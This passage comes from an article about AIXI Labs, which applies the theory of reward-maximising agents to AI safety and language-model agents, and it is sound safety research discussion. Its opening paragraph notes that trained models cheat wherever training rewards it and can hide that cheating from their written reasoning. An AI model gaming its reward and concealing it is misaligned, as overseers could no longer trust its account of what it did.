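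To separate the two views, an experimenter could give a trained model a way to raise its reward that never occurred in training. A model that pursued reward would use it even if it had nothing to do with the original task, while a model that had learned only particular tricks would use it only if it resembled one of those tricks. The model's explanation of its choice wouldn't be enough to settle the question, since models can cheat without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Current evidence counts against the hope that a system trained with reward will pursue what its designers meant, but it doesn't favour AIXI over Turner's account, which also predicts cheating wherever training rewards it.

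### From AIXI to language-model agents

AIXI Labs is betting that the theory will apply. Its founders believe that agents that keep learning over long periods converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful, though they acknowledge the claim needs to be made more rigorous. They are unsure how closely such agents will approach AIXI and how limits on computation affect the preference for simplicity.

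The organisation has two main aims. The first is to strengthen the scientific case that superintelligence could cause human extinction, partly by building a theory of learning that explains modern systems and testing its more surprising predictions. If making superintelligence safe is very difficult, the founders hope clear evidence of this will lead to an earlier pause in development. They say they will also publish findings that weaken the case. The second aim is to turn safer variants of AIXI, especially Cohen's cautious agents, into working prototypes that leading AI companies might adopt. The founders think this is likely to succeed only if making superintelligence safe is fairly easy and there is somewhat more time than many expect.

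The money comes from the Alignment Project of the UK's AI Security Institute and from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, also supports Wyeth. The announcement gives no amounts.

One of the team's plans is MC-AIXI-LLM, a successor to MC-AIXI-CTW. A commenter had suggested a similar agent, in which a language model proposes the possible actions and writes programs that calculate the reward under each hypothesis about the world. The resulting agent would have explicit hypotheses and an explicit reward, so researchers could observe how a safety rule works in practice, though the agent wouldn't be superintelligent.

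Applying the same rules to an ordinary language-model agent would be harder. Pessimism, for example, requires a set of world models and a planner that compares them. A language model provides probabilities for the next token, but Wyeth acknowledges that reinforcement learning produces behaviour without an explicit plan to inspect. He suggests rough substitutes, such as using several expert models to detect unfamiliar inputs, or training only on short-term feedback to discourage long-term planning. The theorems wouldn't automatically cover these substitutes. A detector that missed an important kind of novelty could leave the agent in control when it should call its mentor.

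Some readers worry that this research could make AI more capable. One asked whether a working version of AIXI would turn out well, and what the team would do if it discovered how to improve systems designed only to maximise reward. The team replied that it studies safety arguments for theoretical agents to apply them to existing systems. It won't encourage anyone to use reinforcement learning to make language models more like AIXI, and may argue against doing so. It also expects engineers to find most new capabilities before theorists can explain them.

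AIXI Labs concedes that there is some basis for the worry that its theory could speed up the development of AI. People who had thought a great deal about AIXI or agent foundations arguably played important roles at the companies that built the largest models, and a startup called Q Labs wants to create AIXI itself. Training networks on the output of random programs also shows how the theory can lead to ways of training better predictors. AIXI Labs still plans to publish its research openly, largely because it doubts that there is enough time left for the theory to have this effect.
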